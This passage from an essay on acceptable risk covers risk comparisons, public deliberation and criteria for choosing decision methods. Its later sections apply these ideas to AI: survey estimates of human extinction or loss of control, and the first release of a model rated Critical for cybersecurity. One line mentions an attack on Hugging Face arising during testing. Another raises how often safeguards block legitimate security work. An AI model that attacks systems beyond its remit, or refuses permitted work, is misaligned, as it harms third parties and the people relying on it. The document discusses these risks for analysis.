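People don't accept radiation just because it is natural. The Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to radon, which seeps into houses from the ground. It advises owners of houses with high levels to install a pipe and a fan. Nobody can do much about cosmic rays in Denver, but a homeowner can remove most of the radon fairly cheaply. The risk people should accept from nature therefore depends on their options too.

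### The railway criterion

The European railway standard EN 50126 includes a benchmark called *minimum endogenous mortality*. It starts with the age group least likely to die, children aged 5 to 15, and puts their death rate at two in 10,000 a year. The standard's annex describes deaths from causes such as transport, machines and sport, and excludes disease, even though "endogenous" suggests natural causes.

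A new railway should not raise this rate noticeably. The engineers assume that each person faces risks from about 20 technical systems at once, so the limit for each system is

0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001

or one death per 100,000 people a year, the same as the risk calculated above for Adler and Weinberg's limit. For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains, this allows one death per 50 million hours of travel. Unlike the French GAMAB rule, the criterion works even when there is no existing railway to compare with the new one.

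The starting figure is out of date. In much of western Europe, children of that age now die at about half that rate from all causes combined, so a current figure would make the limit at least twice as strict. But better medicine or safer playgrounds do not seem to be good reasons for a city to change how much it spends on railway signals.

### What the comparison leaves out

In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) wrote that when a manager compares emissions with driving, neighbours are likely to hear that the emissions must be more acceptable because they are less dangerous, and that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. Covello and his colleagues called this "a false argument, based on a flawed premise".

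The argument would work only if the emissions brought at least as much benefit for their risk as driving does and nobody had a better alternative. Suppose a woman's 30-mile daily commute, which lets her earn a salary, exposes her to 0.1 micromorts a day, and the plant's emissions add 0.01. If a $50 filter would eliminate the emissions, the plant should buy it, even though the emissions pose only a tenth of the risk of her commute. If the filter would cost $50 million and the plant disinfects the town's drinking water, she may have good reason to accept the emissions. The comparison with driving is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether the emissions are acceptable.

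She also chose the drive but not the emissions, and that difference would matter even if the two risks were equal. In *Risk*, a guide to controversies over risk, Fischhoff observes that few are only about the size of the risk. They may really be about who benefits or who has the power to decide.

Small risks can also add up, as with the factory that emitted twenty chemicals. A new source that adds one micromort a year easily passes a test of being safer than traffic, but 240 such sources would together be as dangerous as traffic was in the 1970s. Five sources of radiation, each at Adler and Weinberg's limit, would double the average natural dose.

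The railway criterion divides by 20 to allow for this, but if all 20 systems reached the limit, they would double the death rate that the criterion is meant to keep from rising. No one knows whether 20 is the right number, either. A regulator could instead cap the total risk from all sources, but would still have to decide which sources deserved a share. That requires comparing their benefits, since 240 useful products might well be worth 240 micromorts a year.

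### Whether comparisons persuade people

Covello and colleagues sorted risk comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The table paraphrases their examples, which involve a hypothetical plant that makes ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals use to sterilize instruments.

| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a standard, or another estimate | Risks are 40% lower than a year ago |
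| 2 | Alternatives, or the same risk elsewhere | New equipment would cut the worst-case risk from 0.007 to 0.005 cancers |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one source and all sources of the same harm | The risk two miles away is 90% lower than at the nearest home |
| 4 | Costs, benefits, or other causes of the same disease | A yearly chest X-ray carries twice the cancer risk |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Lightning is at least 140 times as dangerous |

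This ranking is about trust, not about what a good decision requires. Fischhoff's approach to acceptable risk depends on comparisons of alternatives, which are only in the second rank, and comparisons of costs and benefits, which are in the fourth. A comparison with a legal standard is in the first rank even if the standard is much too lax.

The lightning example is also wrong by the manual's own figures. The plant's worst-case estimate is 0.007 extra cancers among 3,500 people over 70 years, or two per million. Lightning killed about one American in two million each year, or 35 per million over 70 years, so it was about 17 times as dangerous as the plant, not 140 times. Elsewhere the manual describes the 0.007 cancers as a yearly figure, which would make the plant four times as dangerous as lightning. A neighbour who noticed these errors would have had good reason to distrust the manager.

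Covello and colleagues based the ranking on experience rather than experiments. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* by asking four diverse groups of people to judge the acceptability of 14 statements from the manual. They found no correlation between these judgments and the ranking.

One possible explanation is that people responded to the tone of the statements more than to the type of comparison. In one of the manual's first-rank examples the manager gives out his home phone number, and in a third-rank example he promises to make even a tiny risk smaller if he can. Another is that the participants had no quarrel with a real plant, while the manual was written for managers facing suspicious neighbours. Branden Johnson tested the second explanation in 2003 by adding conflict to the story, and still found little support for the ranking.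 Both studies used imaginary plants, so the ranking might still work better at an angry public meeting.

Sandman later acknowledged that research had not supported all of the manual's conclusions, but he stood by its warning against comparing unrelated risks. He recalled that the chemical industry had mainly wanted the tables of risks, and that he and his co-authors wrote the rest of the manual to soften them. Each table carries a warning that using it for comparisons can damage the manager's credibility.

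A handout from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (2004) suggests saying how a risk is both better and worse than another, or comparing it with one larger risk and one smaller one. This is sensible, but *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, a chapter in a 1989 report from the National Research Council, recommends testing each comparison on an audience first where possible.

### Where comparisons help

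People often need help judging the size of risks. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported that students and members of the League of Women Voters thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought murder killed about as many as stroke, when stroke killed 11 times as many. A short list of death tolls by cause would have corrected both mistakes.

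A rough comparison can be useful when the gap is large. The two estimates for reactor accidents differ by a factor of 100, but even the critics' figure of 2 days is about a hundredth of the loss from motor vehicles. Someone who opposes reactors because of nuclear waste or the spread of weapons can accept this comparison and still oppose them.

Comparisons can also reveal inconsistent policies. In 1987 the biochemist Bruce Ames and colleagues ranked possible cancer hazards, using an index based largely on animal tests. Drinking a litre a day from the worst contaminated well in Silicon Valley scored 4, while eating two tablespoons of peanut butter a day scored 30. Without this comparison, people might not ask why an agency closes the well but does nothing about peanut butter. The agency should be able to explain, and it may have a good reason, such as that clean water is available from another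 well.

The most useful entries in Cohen and Lee's catalogue may be the negative ones, the measures that lengthen life. Unlike most entries, a smoke alarm is something a person can decide to buy. It adds an average of 10 days of life, five times as much as eliminating all reactor accidents would add on the critics' estimate.

### The aeroplane comparison for AI

In a March 2023 *New York Times* essay about AI, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board. The 10% figure came from a 2022 survey in which, they wrote, half of more than 700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future.

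The comparison conveys the size of the estimate well. By Wilson's figures, the imaginary flight is 100,000 times as dangerous as a real 1,000-mile flight, and no aviation authority would allow it to take off. The essay also raised the problem of consent by describing AI companies as racing to put all of humanity on the plane.

But aircraft engineers have test results and crash records, while the AI researchers were guessing about systems that didn't exist yet. Fewer than 200 of them answered the question that produced the 10% figure. The median answer to a similar question, which didn't mention failure to control AI, was 5%. A much larger survey in 2023 also produced medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

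The unit matters here too, because a flight lasts a few hours and the survey question had no time limit. Spreading the 10% evenly over 50 years gives about 0.2% a year, less than a quarter of the average American's yearly chance of dying from any cause in the 1970s. Someone who wanted to reassure the public could draw that comparison from the same survey answer, but it would hide the difference between many separate deaths and the end of humanity.

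In the plane comparison, a passenger who refuses to board can go home safely. Bostrom compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, which makes a 10% risk seem worth taking. Readers who find the plane comparison more convincing may just disagree with Bostrom about what happens to people who refuse the risk. In their simplest forms, both comparisons leave out the option of waiting for a safer plane or a better surgeon.

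## Combining analysis with public deliberation

When people share a risk, whether they are neighbours or all of humanity, those who disagree about it can't each choose a different option. One person living near a reactor may want the cheap electricity and another may want the plant closed, but both have to live with whatever the government decides.

Economists call a good *public* if everyone gets the same amount, whatever each person would have chosen. Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, pointed out that the risk from a reactor fits this definition. A car buyer can pay extra for a safer car, but a government has to choose one level of reactor safety for everybody, and some people will lose whatever it chooses. To show that one level is best for society, an analyst would have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Jackson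 and Kunreuther argued that standard economics offers no guidance on how to do this, so analysis alone can't determine a single acceptable risk.

### Why a vote may not settle it

The obvious alternative is to vote. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose among the three ways of storing the poisonous gas. K is the cheap tank, L is the expensive one with the fewest expected deaths, and M is the set of small tanks. The workers care most about safety. The customers would pay for M's extra safety but not for L's. The neighbours dislike M because the small tanks would be closest to their houses, and they prefer K to L because building L would mean years of heavy traffic.

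| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | L | M | K |
| Customers | M | K | L |
| Neighbours | K | L | M |

Two of the three groups prefer L to M, two prefer M to K, and two prefer K to L. Whichever option the company builds, a majority would rather have a different one. If the groups vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

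Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting isn't the only method with this problem. When people may rank three or more options in any order, no rule can always combine their rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if everyone does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking may always prevail. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the theorem by using how much people would pay as well as what they prefer, but this gives more weight to people with more money.

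Cycles like this one don't arise if everyone places the options along the same line, such as from cheapest to safest, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Discussion may help people see a problem this way. In a 2013 study of a series of organised public discussions, Christian List and colleagues found that participants' rankings usually moved closer to this pattern, especially on issues they had not thought much about before. Participants could still disagree about the best option, but a majority vote would be less likely to produce a cycle.

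Jackson and Kunreuther thought that regulators usually avoided the disagreement by turning it into a technical problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactors to have an emergency cooling system, assumed the system would work, and therefore left overheating of the core out of the accidents it used to evaluate plants. So it had no reason to compare how designs would behave if the core overheated, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. People who would have paid more for a design with a smaller chance of catastrophe were never shown that option.

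Research on public attitudes couldn't determine what level of risk is acceptable either. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a threshold of socially acceptable risk, because societies rarely decide about risk by itself. They decide about activities that also have benefits and less tangible effects, and nobody knew how people weighed these against each other.

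### The analytic-deliberative process

The best-known proposal for making such decisions is *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council. It recommended an *analytic-deliberative process*, in which technical analysis and discussion among affected people repeatedly inform each other. The report's first chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, describes analysis as the use of rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation as discussion, reflection and persuasion. The committee wrote that no amount of analysis could show whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people.

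A later chapter, the National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, explains how the two fit together. One of its examples is an imaginary state agency that is considering whether owners of wells with high levels of radon should have to install removal equipment before they sell their property. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. *Framing the problem.* Officials, scientists and affected people discuss what the decision is about. They might ask whether the trouble is the sale of contaminated property or the fact that families are drinking the water now.
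2. *Designing the process.* The agency and representatives of the affected groups agree on who will take part and what the analysts will study. Measurements of exposure can identify affected people who don't know that they are affected.
3. *Choosing options and outcomes.* Analysts make rough estimates to see which outcomes are large enough to study closely, and residents suggest others. Farmers might ask what radon does to their animals.
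4. *Gathering and interpreting information.* Specialists do most of the measuring and modelling. People who know the wells can correct unrealistic assumptions, and they help to work out what the results mean for the decision.
5. *Synthesis.* Experts summarise what they know and where they disagree, in a form that both officials and residents can use.

People may have to return to an earlier step at any point. For example, if answering the farmers' question reveals a serious danger to livestock, the agency may have to reconsider the options. The officials with legal authority still make the final decision.

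Different people can lead different steps of a decision. In a model that Ortwin Renn and colleagues used in western Europe, mostly for waste sites, project staff first interview interest groups and list every outcome that any of them cares about. Technical experts then estimate how each option would affect each outcome, and record their disagreements on video. Finally, a panel of citizens, often chosen at random, watches the videos, questions the experts and recommends an option. The interest groups therefore influence what the experts study but don't make the final recommendation.

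The Florida Power Corporation used a simpler arrangement in 1989 to find a site for a coal-fired power station. Its staff and an outside group of community leaders, including environmentalists, separately weighted the criteria for rejecting sites. After seeing both sets of weights, the staff moved theirs closer to the outsiders'. Consultants then used the weights to reduce 172 possible areas to 61, then 21, then 6, and finally to one preferred site and two alternates. The outside group also added the criterion that the plant should be near land people had already disturbed. The company's experts had missed this criterion, which strongly influenced the choice.

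The National Academies committee didn't recommend so much effort for every decision. It thought agencies could handle most routine cases, such as renewing a discharge permit, with standard procedures, as long as they had discussed those procedures widely beforehand.

### Negotiating a rule for drinking water

Water companies add chlorine to drinking water to kill germs, but it reacts with natural material in the water to form by-products, some of which cause cancer. In the early 1990s, a legal settlement gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) until June 1994 to propose a rule on these by-products, but the agency didn't think it had the data to defend one in court. According to the National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, it therefore invited likely opponents to negotiate the rule with it.

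An outside firm interviewed more than 40 organisations to find out who was affected. EPA proposed a committee of 17 people and added one more after public comment. The members represented water suppliers, environmentalists, consumers, public agencies and other interests. Makers of chlorine and treatment equipment also wanted a seat, but they had an obvious stake in keeping chlorine in use. They got a place on a technical working group instead, and a representative put their case at the first session. EPA also provided three experts to advise members whose organisations had none.

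The committee met eight times between November 1992 and June 1993. EPA had described the problem as a trade-off between cancer and infection, to be solved by limiting the by-products. Some members thought it would be better to remove the natural material before adding chlorine, by protecting rivers and reservoirs or filtering the water first. The committee left this dispute open at first and listed the goals of a good rule, such as protecting health, remaining affordable and taking account of unusually vulnerable people.

 

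Twenty-three specialists on water treatment briefed the committee, and the working group evaluated treatment methods against its criteria. Answers often led to new requests. When members asked what each method would cost nationally, the working group replied that it first needed better data on untreated water across the country.

The committee reduced 16 policy options to three and had the working group compare their costs and benefits. It eventually proposed three rules together. One limited the by-products, one strengthened the treatment of river and lake water, and one required large suppliers to collect the missing data. The members agreed to negotiate again once they had the data. Those who favoured strict limits insisted on writing very low provisional limits into the second stage, so that everyone would have a reason to return to the negotiations.

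One member, who represented small, mostly rural suppliers, walked out because he decided he could do more for them by lobbying Congress. These suppliers had never accepted that a rule was needed. In 1994 the Senate passed amendments that would have eased the burden on small suppliers, but the bill never became law.

EPA issued the final by-products rule in December 1998, six years after the talks began. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1998) estimated that the rule would protect 20 million more households than earlier by-products rules. In a later notice, EPA said the rule was based on the 1992–93 agreements and those of a second advisory committee.

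The chlorine industry sued anyway, because EPA had considered raising its health goal for chloroform, one of the by-products, from zero to 300 parts per billion but kept it at zero. The Chlorine Chemistry Council complained in *C3 Washington Update 99* (1999) that this decision ignored the best available science, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2000. The enforceable limits survived because the dispute concerned only the goal, which was not binding.

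The negotiation produced options that EPA had not started with. This is good evidence that it improved the list, but weaker evidence that negotiation prevents conflict. In 1997, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared negotiated federal rules with ordinary ones and found that negotiation neither saved much time nor reduced lawsuits.

### Does taking part make people accept the result?

Most people affected by a decision never attend a meeting about it, so their acceptance depends on what they hear afterwards. *Using Risk Communication to Disclose the Outcome of a Participatory Decision‐Making Process* (Arvai, 2003) tested this with policies on the risks of space exploration. Compared with a control group, people who learned that a policy came from a participatory process supported it more and thought its risks were lower and its benefits higher.

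That last result is a little worrying, because holding a public meeting doesn't by itself make a rocket safer. An agency could exploit the effect by advertising a consultation that changed nothing. Participants were also more satisfied with the process than with the decision. Arvai concluded that the better reason to involve the public is that it can improve decisions, and that it may be premature to treat participation as a way of winning acceptance.

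*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments on how procedures and outcomes affect people's acceptance of decisions. In one, participants imagined that their town was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied whether experts, politicians or a referendum decided, and whether participants got the outcome they wanted. Across the experiments, getting the preferred outcome mattered far more for acceptance than the procedure did.

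A procedure can matter to people and still have little effect on whether they accept a decision. Suppose a better procedure raises perceived fairness by two points on a ten-point scale, and each point of fairness raises acceptance by 0.3 points. The better procedure then adds only 0.6 points to acceptance. If the wrong outcome lowers acceptance by three points, no realistic improvement in procedure will make up for it.

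These findings are compatible with Arvai's, since they also show an effect, though a small one. However, few of the people in such experiments had as much at stake as people who live beside a chemical plant, and they read about a process rather than spending months in one.

In 2001, Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and colleagues, including Fischhoff, reported a study in which 218 risk managers ranked the health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school, both alone and by deliberating in groups. The participants ranked the risks as a whole and also said how much weight they gave to features such as the number of deaths. The two methods gave reasonably consistent rankings. The groups largely agreed with each other, and most participants were satisfied with the process and the result.

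This suggests that people can deliberate about many risks without producing arbitrary answers. But the participants were professionals, and no real child's safety depended on their answers. Ranking risks also differs from choosing among options. A school might sensibly deal with its tenth-largest risk first if a $20 repair would remove it.

The National Research Council reviewed the wider evidence in 2008 and concluded that participation, when done well, improves both the quality and the legitimacy of environmental decisions. One of its main sources was Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford's study of 239 cases. Researchers are more likely to write up a process that reached a result than one that collapsed, and "when done well" excludes many failures. The review is therefore stronger evidence for careful participation than for participation in general.

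### Whether a fair process makes a risk legitimate

The National Academies committee supported broad participation because governments should have the consent of the governed, people outside the expert community know useful things, and participation may reduce conflict. The experiments on acceptance are mainly relevant to the last reason. People could have a right to be heard even if participation never changed anyone's mind.

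A fair process can give the losing side a reason to comply with a decision, but it can't make a bad option good. If a panel chose the dangerous tank because nobody had mentioned a cheaper and safer one, the neighbours would have good reason to reopen the decision, even if they had been given a fair hearing. Participants also have to understand the choice. *Acceptable input* (2005) argues that the legitimacy of deliberation depends on this, and recommends using decision analysis to identify the most relevant facts.

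#### Organised interests

Companies and campaign groups can pay people to attend every meeting and check every study. Jackson and Kunreuther thought the risks the public faced resulted more from bargaining among such groups than from any social judgement about acceptable risk. Any side that prefers the default can also keep asking for more analysis, as can an agency that wants to delay a decision.

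Organisers can reduce these advantages by paying for independent experts, as EPA did, or by leaving the recommendation to randomly chosen citizens. To prevent endless delay, the National Academies committee suggested that participants agree in advance on a deadline or a voting rule. Under one such rule, it takes two members to block a proposal. A group that loses can still take its case to Congress.

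#### Cost

A decision about one staircase does not justify eight months of meetings, but leaving the public out of larger decisions can be expensive too. EPA spent $6 million reassessing the health risks of dioxin, a toxic by-product of industry and incineration, and did not settle the scientific dispute. The National Academies committee noted that even if it had, people deciding where to put an incinerator would still have needed to know about other chemicals, fairness and property values.

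Participation can also be modest. Before air-dropping rabies vaccine for raccoons, New Jersey officials used a survey and public meetings to find out what worried people. They found wide support and went ahead with the trial.

#### Unrepresentative participants

People who volunteer for public meetings tend to have stronger views and more free time than their neighbours. Random selection reduces this bias, but a small panel can still leave out small groups. If farmworkers are 2% of the population, a random panel of 25 has about a 60% chance of including none. Organisers can reserve seats for the people most exposed to the risk, though someone then has to decide which groups deserve them.

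#### Participation after the decision

In East Liverpool, Ohio, a company began planning a hazardous waste incinerator in 1980 and built it between 1990 and 1992. EPA didn't begin a new formal risk assessment until 1992. Draft results put the cancer risk to a nearby resident below one in a million, but many residents didn't trust the results. According to the National Academies, opponents argued that approval was virtually certain whatever the assessment found, because so much had already been spent.

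Supporters replied, reasonably, that nobody could measure the incinerator's emissions without running it. But residents could still have discussed other ways of handling the waste ten years earlier, and EPA could have announced before construction which test results would keep the incinerator closed.

Even early participation achieves little if the authorities are free to ignore it. In the early 1990s, California involved many citizens in ranking its environmental risks, but the governor then distanced himself from the findings. In Renn's model, the agency ideally promises in advance to carry out the panel's recommendation if it can.

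#### People who cannot attend

A town can invite everyone who lives near a chemical plant to deliberate, but not the people downstream in another country or those who will live there in 200 years. Organisers can appoint someone to speak for them, but future people can't correct or replace their representative, even a conscientious one.

Protecting people who are absent from the deliberation is one of the better reasons to combine it with a fixed limit on risk. The participants could choose freely among options that keep the risk to absent people below a certain level. They would still have to choose that level, but they could do so before they knew which option it would rule out.

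### Public deliberation about AI

AI companies have begun to ask the public about some of their decisions. In June 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal in which members of the public would discuss how AI agents should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should respond to requests, and had changed some of its guidelines as a result. This was closer to a survey than a deliberation. Both projects concerned the behaviour of products, and neither asked people to choose among ways of releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe.

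A decision about releasing an AI model would be harder to discuss in public than the drinking-water decision, partly because there would be less time. The drinking-water committee met for eight months, while OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks. OpenAI also can't publish everything it knows about a model's hacking skills without helping criminals.

Both problems are smaller if people deliberate about the general policy before a particular model is ready. A panel could consider who should get advanced cyber capabilities first, and how often safeguards should be allowed to block legitimate security work. It could hear from hospitals and small software companies, which an attack might harm even if they had never used the model.

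The panel should also be free to question how the decision is framed, because a discussion limited to the terms of release would leave out dangers that arise during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

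## How the approaches compare

A government facing a risky decision can leave it to engineers, look for a precedent, commission an analysis, hold a public discussion, or combine several of these. To choose sensibly, it needs to know what a good method should do. In their 1980 report, Fischhoff and colleagues set out seven criteria and rated professional judgment, bootstrapping and formal analysis on each.

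### Seven criteria for a method

Each criterion comes down to a fairly simple question:

- *Comprehensiveness*: does the method cover all the important options, consequences and uncertainties?
- *Logical soundness*: do its conclusions follow from its assumptions without contradiction?
- *Practicality*: can people use it with the time, money and data they have?
- *Openness to evaluation*: can outsiders see how it reached a result and find mistakes?
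- *Political acceptability*: will the people who have to live with the decision put up with the method?
- *Institutional compatibility*: does it suit the laws and organisations that have to apply it?
- *Conduciveness to learning*: does using it make the next decision better?

The criteria can conflict. Considering more consequences makes an analysis more comprehensive but also slower and more expensive. Openness can also make a method less popular, since an agency that publishes the monetary value it puts on a life invites an argument that a committee avoids when it chooses a safety factor.

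Institutional compatibility varies from country to country. In *Organisational Responses to Hazard*, Barry Turner (1982) cites a comparison in which the British way of handling workplace and environmental hazards is "closed consensual", the Swedish way "open consensual" and the American way "open adversary". A rule that experts and employers settle privately might work well in Britain. In the United States, opponents would probably challenge it in court, and the agency would need a written record to defend it.

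Political acceptability is an awkward criterion because a method can satisfy it by giving powerful groups what they want.

### How the methods score

The ratings in the 1980 report were the opinions of five authors, not measurements, and other people could apply the same criteria and disagree.

The ratings in this table draw on later evidence about embankments, chemical regulation and driverless cars, and are not those of the 1980 report. They are also a matter of opinion, and they assume a fairly familiar hazard.

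| Criterion | Professional judgment | Bootstrapping | Formal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Logical soundness | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Practicality | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Openness to evaluation | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Political acceptability | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Institutional compatibility | Good | Good | Fair |
| Conduciveness to learning | Fair | Poor | Good |

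Formal analysis is strongest on logic and openness because critics can redo the calculation. Professional judgment is poor on openness, since a single safety factor can hide a fifty-fold difference in the chance of failure, but it is easy to use because the codes and inspectors already exist. Bootstrapping is poor on logic because people may have tolerated an old risk only because they had no better option. It also does little for learning if regulators keep copying a standard without asking whether it was right.

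The best method overall depends on how much each criterion matters, as well as on the ratings. Suppose a regulator scores formal analysis 8 out of 10 for openness and 3 for practicality, and professional judgment 3 for openness and 9 for practicality. If the two criteria count equally, professional judgment has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If openness counts twice as much as practicality, formal analysis has the higher average, about 6.3 to 5. An official with a deadline and a resident who distrusts the official could agree on every score and still choose different methods.

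An average score can also hide a fatal weakness. A method that gives contradictory answers isn't worth using just because it is cheap, so it may be better to set a minimum score for each criterion before adding them up.

### Matching the method to the problem

Since nobody knows how to get the right answer to these problems, Fischhoff and colleagues advised people to focus on avoiding mistakes. People from different disciplines notice different mistakes, so the group recommended using several methods and repeating an analysis after people have criticised it. Their conclusions also suggest which method to rely on most for a given problem.

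Engineers have seen many similar cases of a routine hazard, and a code can record what they learned. But even the best experts may not fully understand a hazard that is new and complex, and people outside the profession may know something important that the experts have missed.

Formal analysis is much more useful when the data are good, because the result depends less on guesses. When the data are poor, analysts can still work out which guesses would change the decision, but running more tests or leaving a wider safety margin may be wiser than trusting the calculated best option.

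If nearly everyone agrees on what matters, experts can apply those values without consulting people each time. If people disagree, or have never thought about the question, someone has to help them discuss what matters. Fischhoff and colleagues thought that trying to separate facts from values helped, but doubted that anyone could do so completely. Values affect which facts people look for, and what they find can change their values.

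Using several methods helps most when they can go wrong in different ways. If an engineer and an economist both use the same list of possible accidents, their agreement doesn't show that the list is complete. Disagreement can be more informative. If an analysis favours a new guard but past practice suggests that buyers are content without one, a regulator should find out whether the buyers knew about the danger.

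#### A routine hazard: power mowers

In *Decision Making for Low Probability Events*, Howard Kunreuther (1982) discussed an American proposal to make power mowers safer. Moving blades injured about 75,000 people a year, and nearly 10,000 of the injuries involved losing fingers or toes. The proposed standard would have added $35 to the price of a mower, and manufacturers thought it was too strict.

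Mower safety is a good problem for engineers and analysts because the injuries are common enough to count and hardly anyone disputes that losing a toe is bad. If Americans buy five million mowers a year, the standard costs $175 million a year. If it eventually prevents half the injuries, it costs about $4,700 per injury prevented, or about $9,300 if half the owners disable the safety device. An analyst can check whether either figure is worth paying, and engineers can look for a device that is harder to disable.

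The regulator should also ask whether a rule is necessary. Fischhoff and colleagues recommended strengthening other controls on hazards, for example by reforming product liability and telling consumers more about risks. Kunreuther mentions a man who received $6,000 after losing part of his foot, although the manual had warned against mowing wet grass. If every injured person collected that much, preventing half the injuries would save manufacturers $45 per mower, giving them a financial reason to add the $35 device without a rule. If only one in ten collected, manufacturers would save $4.50 per mower, too little to justify the device financially.

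Since 1982, the regulator's standard has required the blade of a new walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle.

#### A new hazard: the first release of a Critical model

This applies Fischhoff and colleagues' advice to the release of AI models, which they did not write about. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, so the company had no record of earlier releases at that level. People also disagree about how much security to give up for useful software.

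No one should decide such a case by one method alone. Security experts can test what the model does and suggest options, but their training doesn't equip them to estimate how many criminals will try to use it. Analysts can calculate which release policy is best under a range of assumptions, without claiming to know the true chance of a catastrophe. Public discussion can help settle the general policy in advance.

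OpenAI's actual procedure was practical, since the company reached a decision within weeks, and it suited an organisation that already had a safety group. It was less comprehensive, at least in public, because *Path to Astra* didn't discuss keeping the model for internal use. It was also only partly open to evaluation. OpenAI published test results, but outsiders usually can't test the version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

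Giving a small group the advanced capabilities first was a sensible way to learn, because OpenAI could watch what the testers did and withdraw their access if something went wrong. It would learn less about criminals, who behave differently from testers, so a trial without incidents would be only modest evidence that wider access was safe.

### Whether choosing a method is political

Fischhoff and colleagues thought that choosing a method is also a political choice about "who should rule and what should matter". This is easiest to see when authorities disagree about the method. In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of their major rules. Yet in the vinyl chloride case, as Fischhoff notes, the court told the Environmental Protection Agency not to consider cost when deciding what level of risk was acceptable. The order left out who would bear the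 costs and risks, while the ruling left out what society might gain from cheaper production. Better measurements of vinyl chloride could not have settled which approach was right.

Kunreuther describes a similar conflict over terminals for liquefied natural gas, where a disastrous accident is possible but very unlikely. In some assessments, a site was acceptable if the probability of a catastrophe was below a critical level. Others were based on the worst case, with little weight given to its probability. A gas company has an obvious reason to prefer the first method, and people who live nearby may prefer the second.

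Even people who use the same method have to decide whose interests count most. Kunreuther's example is smoking, which killed about 350,000 Americans a year. Doing nothing favours smokers and the tobacco industry, while banning cigarettes works against them, so the ranking of policies depends on the weight given to each group. Economists often defend adding up everyone's gains and losses by saying that the winners could compensate the losers. Fischhoff replies that the winners don't have to, and that people who expect to lose repeatedly may want compensation each time.

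A method doesn't always help the same side. Many environmentalists distrust cost-benefit analysis because it can make clean air look too expensive. But in 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency used it to justify removing most of the lead from petrol, because the health benefits were much larger than the cost to refiners. The claim that each method favours particular interests is therefore more useful as a warning to check who gains than as a way to predict the result.

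Some methods are better than others, even when the choice among them is political. Under a criterion line on an FN curve, two tanks can pass if they have separate owners but fail if they have the same owner, which is a mistake whichever side benefits. A legislature can reasonably choose between a method that stresses fairness and one that stresses total lives saved, but it has no good reason to choose an inconsistent one.

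### Criticism of the whole framing

In 1982 Harry Otway, a risk researcher, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst, published *Beyond Acceptable Risk: On the Social Acceptability of Technologies*. They argued that people judge a technology by much more than its risk, including whether they chose to be exposed, whether they have any control over the danger, and whether the benefits go to somebody else. People may also oppose a technology because they distrust the institutions in charge or dislike the kind of society it seems to bring. Anyone who treats such a dispute as a question about safety may therefore miss what people object to.

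Fischhoff and colleagues can answer part of this criticism. They had already said that people choose options, not risks, and the consequences of an option can include unfairness, anxiety or loss of control. By 1994 Fischhoff thought it might be best to speak of a "societally acceptable technology", which is close to Otway and von Winterfeldt's subtitle. He also accepted that benefits need not be economic and might include peace of mind.

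But calling a problem one of "acceptable risk" still affects who is assigned to solve it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, could decide how safe a reactor had to be but not whether the country should rely on nuclear power. Someone who objected to nuclear power altogether could give evidence about valves and cooling systems, but the Commission had no authority to rule on that objection.

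Objections to the decision-maker are harder to answer. Suppose a chemical company hid a leak ten years ago and now wants to build a second plant. An analyst can count the neighbours' distrust against the plant, but a large enough saving will then outweigh it. The neighbours may mean that the company has lost the right to decide, which no weight in the calculation can express. Fischhoff accepted that people "quite legitimately" care as much about how decisions are made as about the decisions themselves. He hoped only for "fewer, but better conflicts", and warned that offering analysis as a substitute for an acceptable political process would make a controversy worse.

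Turner raises a more basic doubt. He cites the sociologist Renée Fox, who found that people she studied in Zaire saw events as good or bad, and always as the result of a definite force, often a supernatural one. This view left no room for probability, which the five steps of a decision require. An official could still ask people who think this way which outcomes they fear and which options they prefer, but would have to explain or defend the probabilities separately.

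Finally, people may accept a technology that is unfair to others. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* argues that studies of social acceptance can miss morally important features of a technology, especially when its risks cross borders or last for generations. A town might welcome a nuclear waste store for the jobs, and the store could be the best of the town's options, but the town's consent wouldn't show that the store was fair to people in the next country or to those who will have to guard it after the jobs have gone.

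## Judging a frontier model against what competitors release

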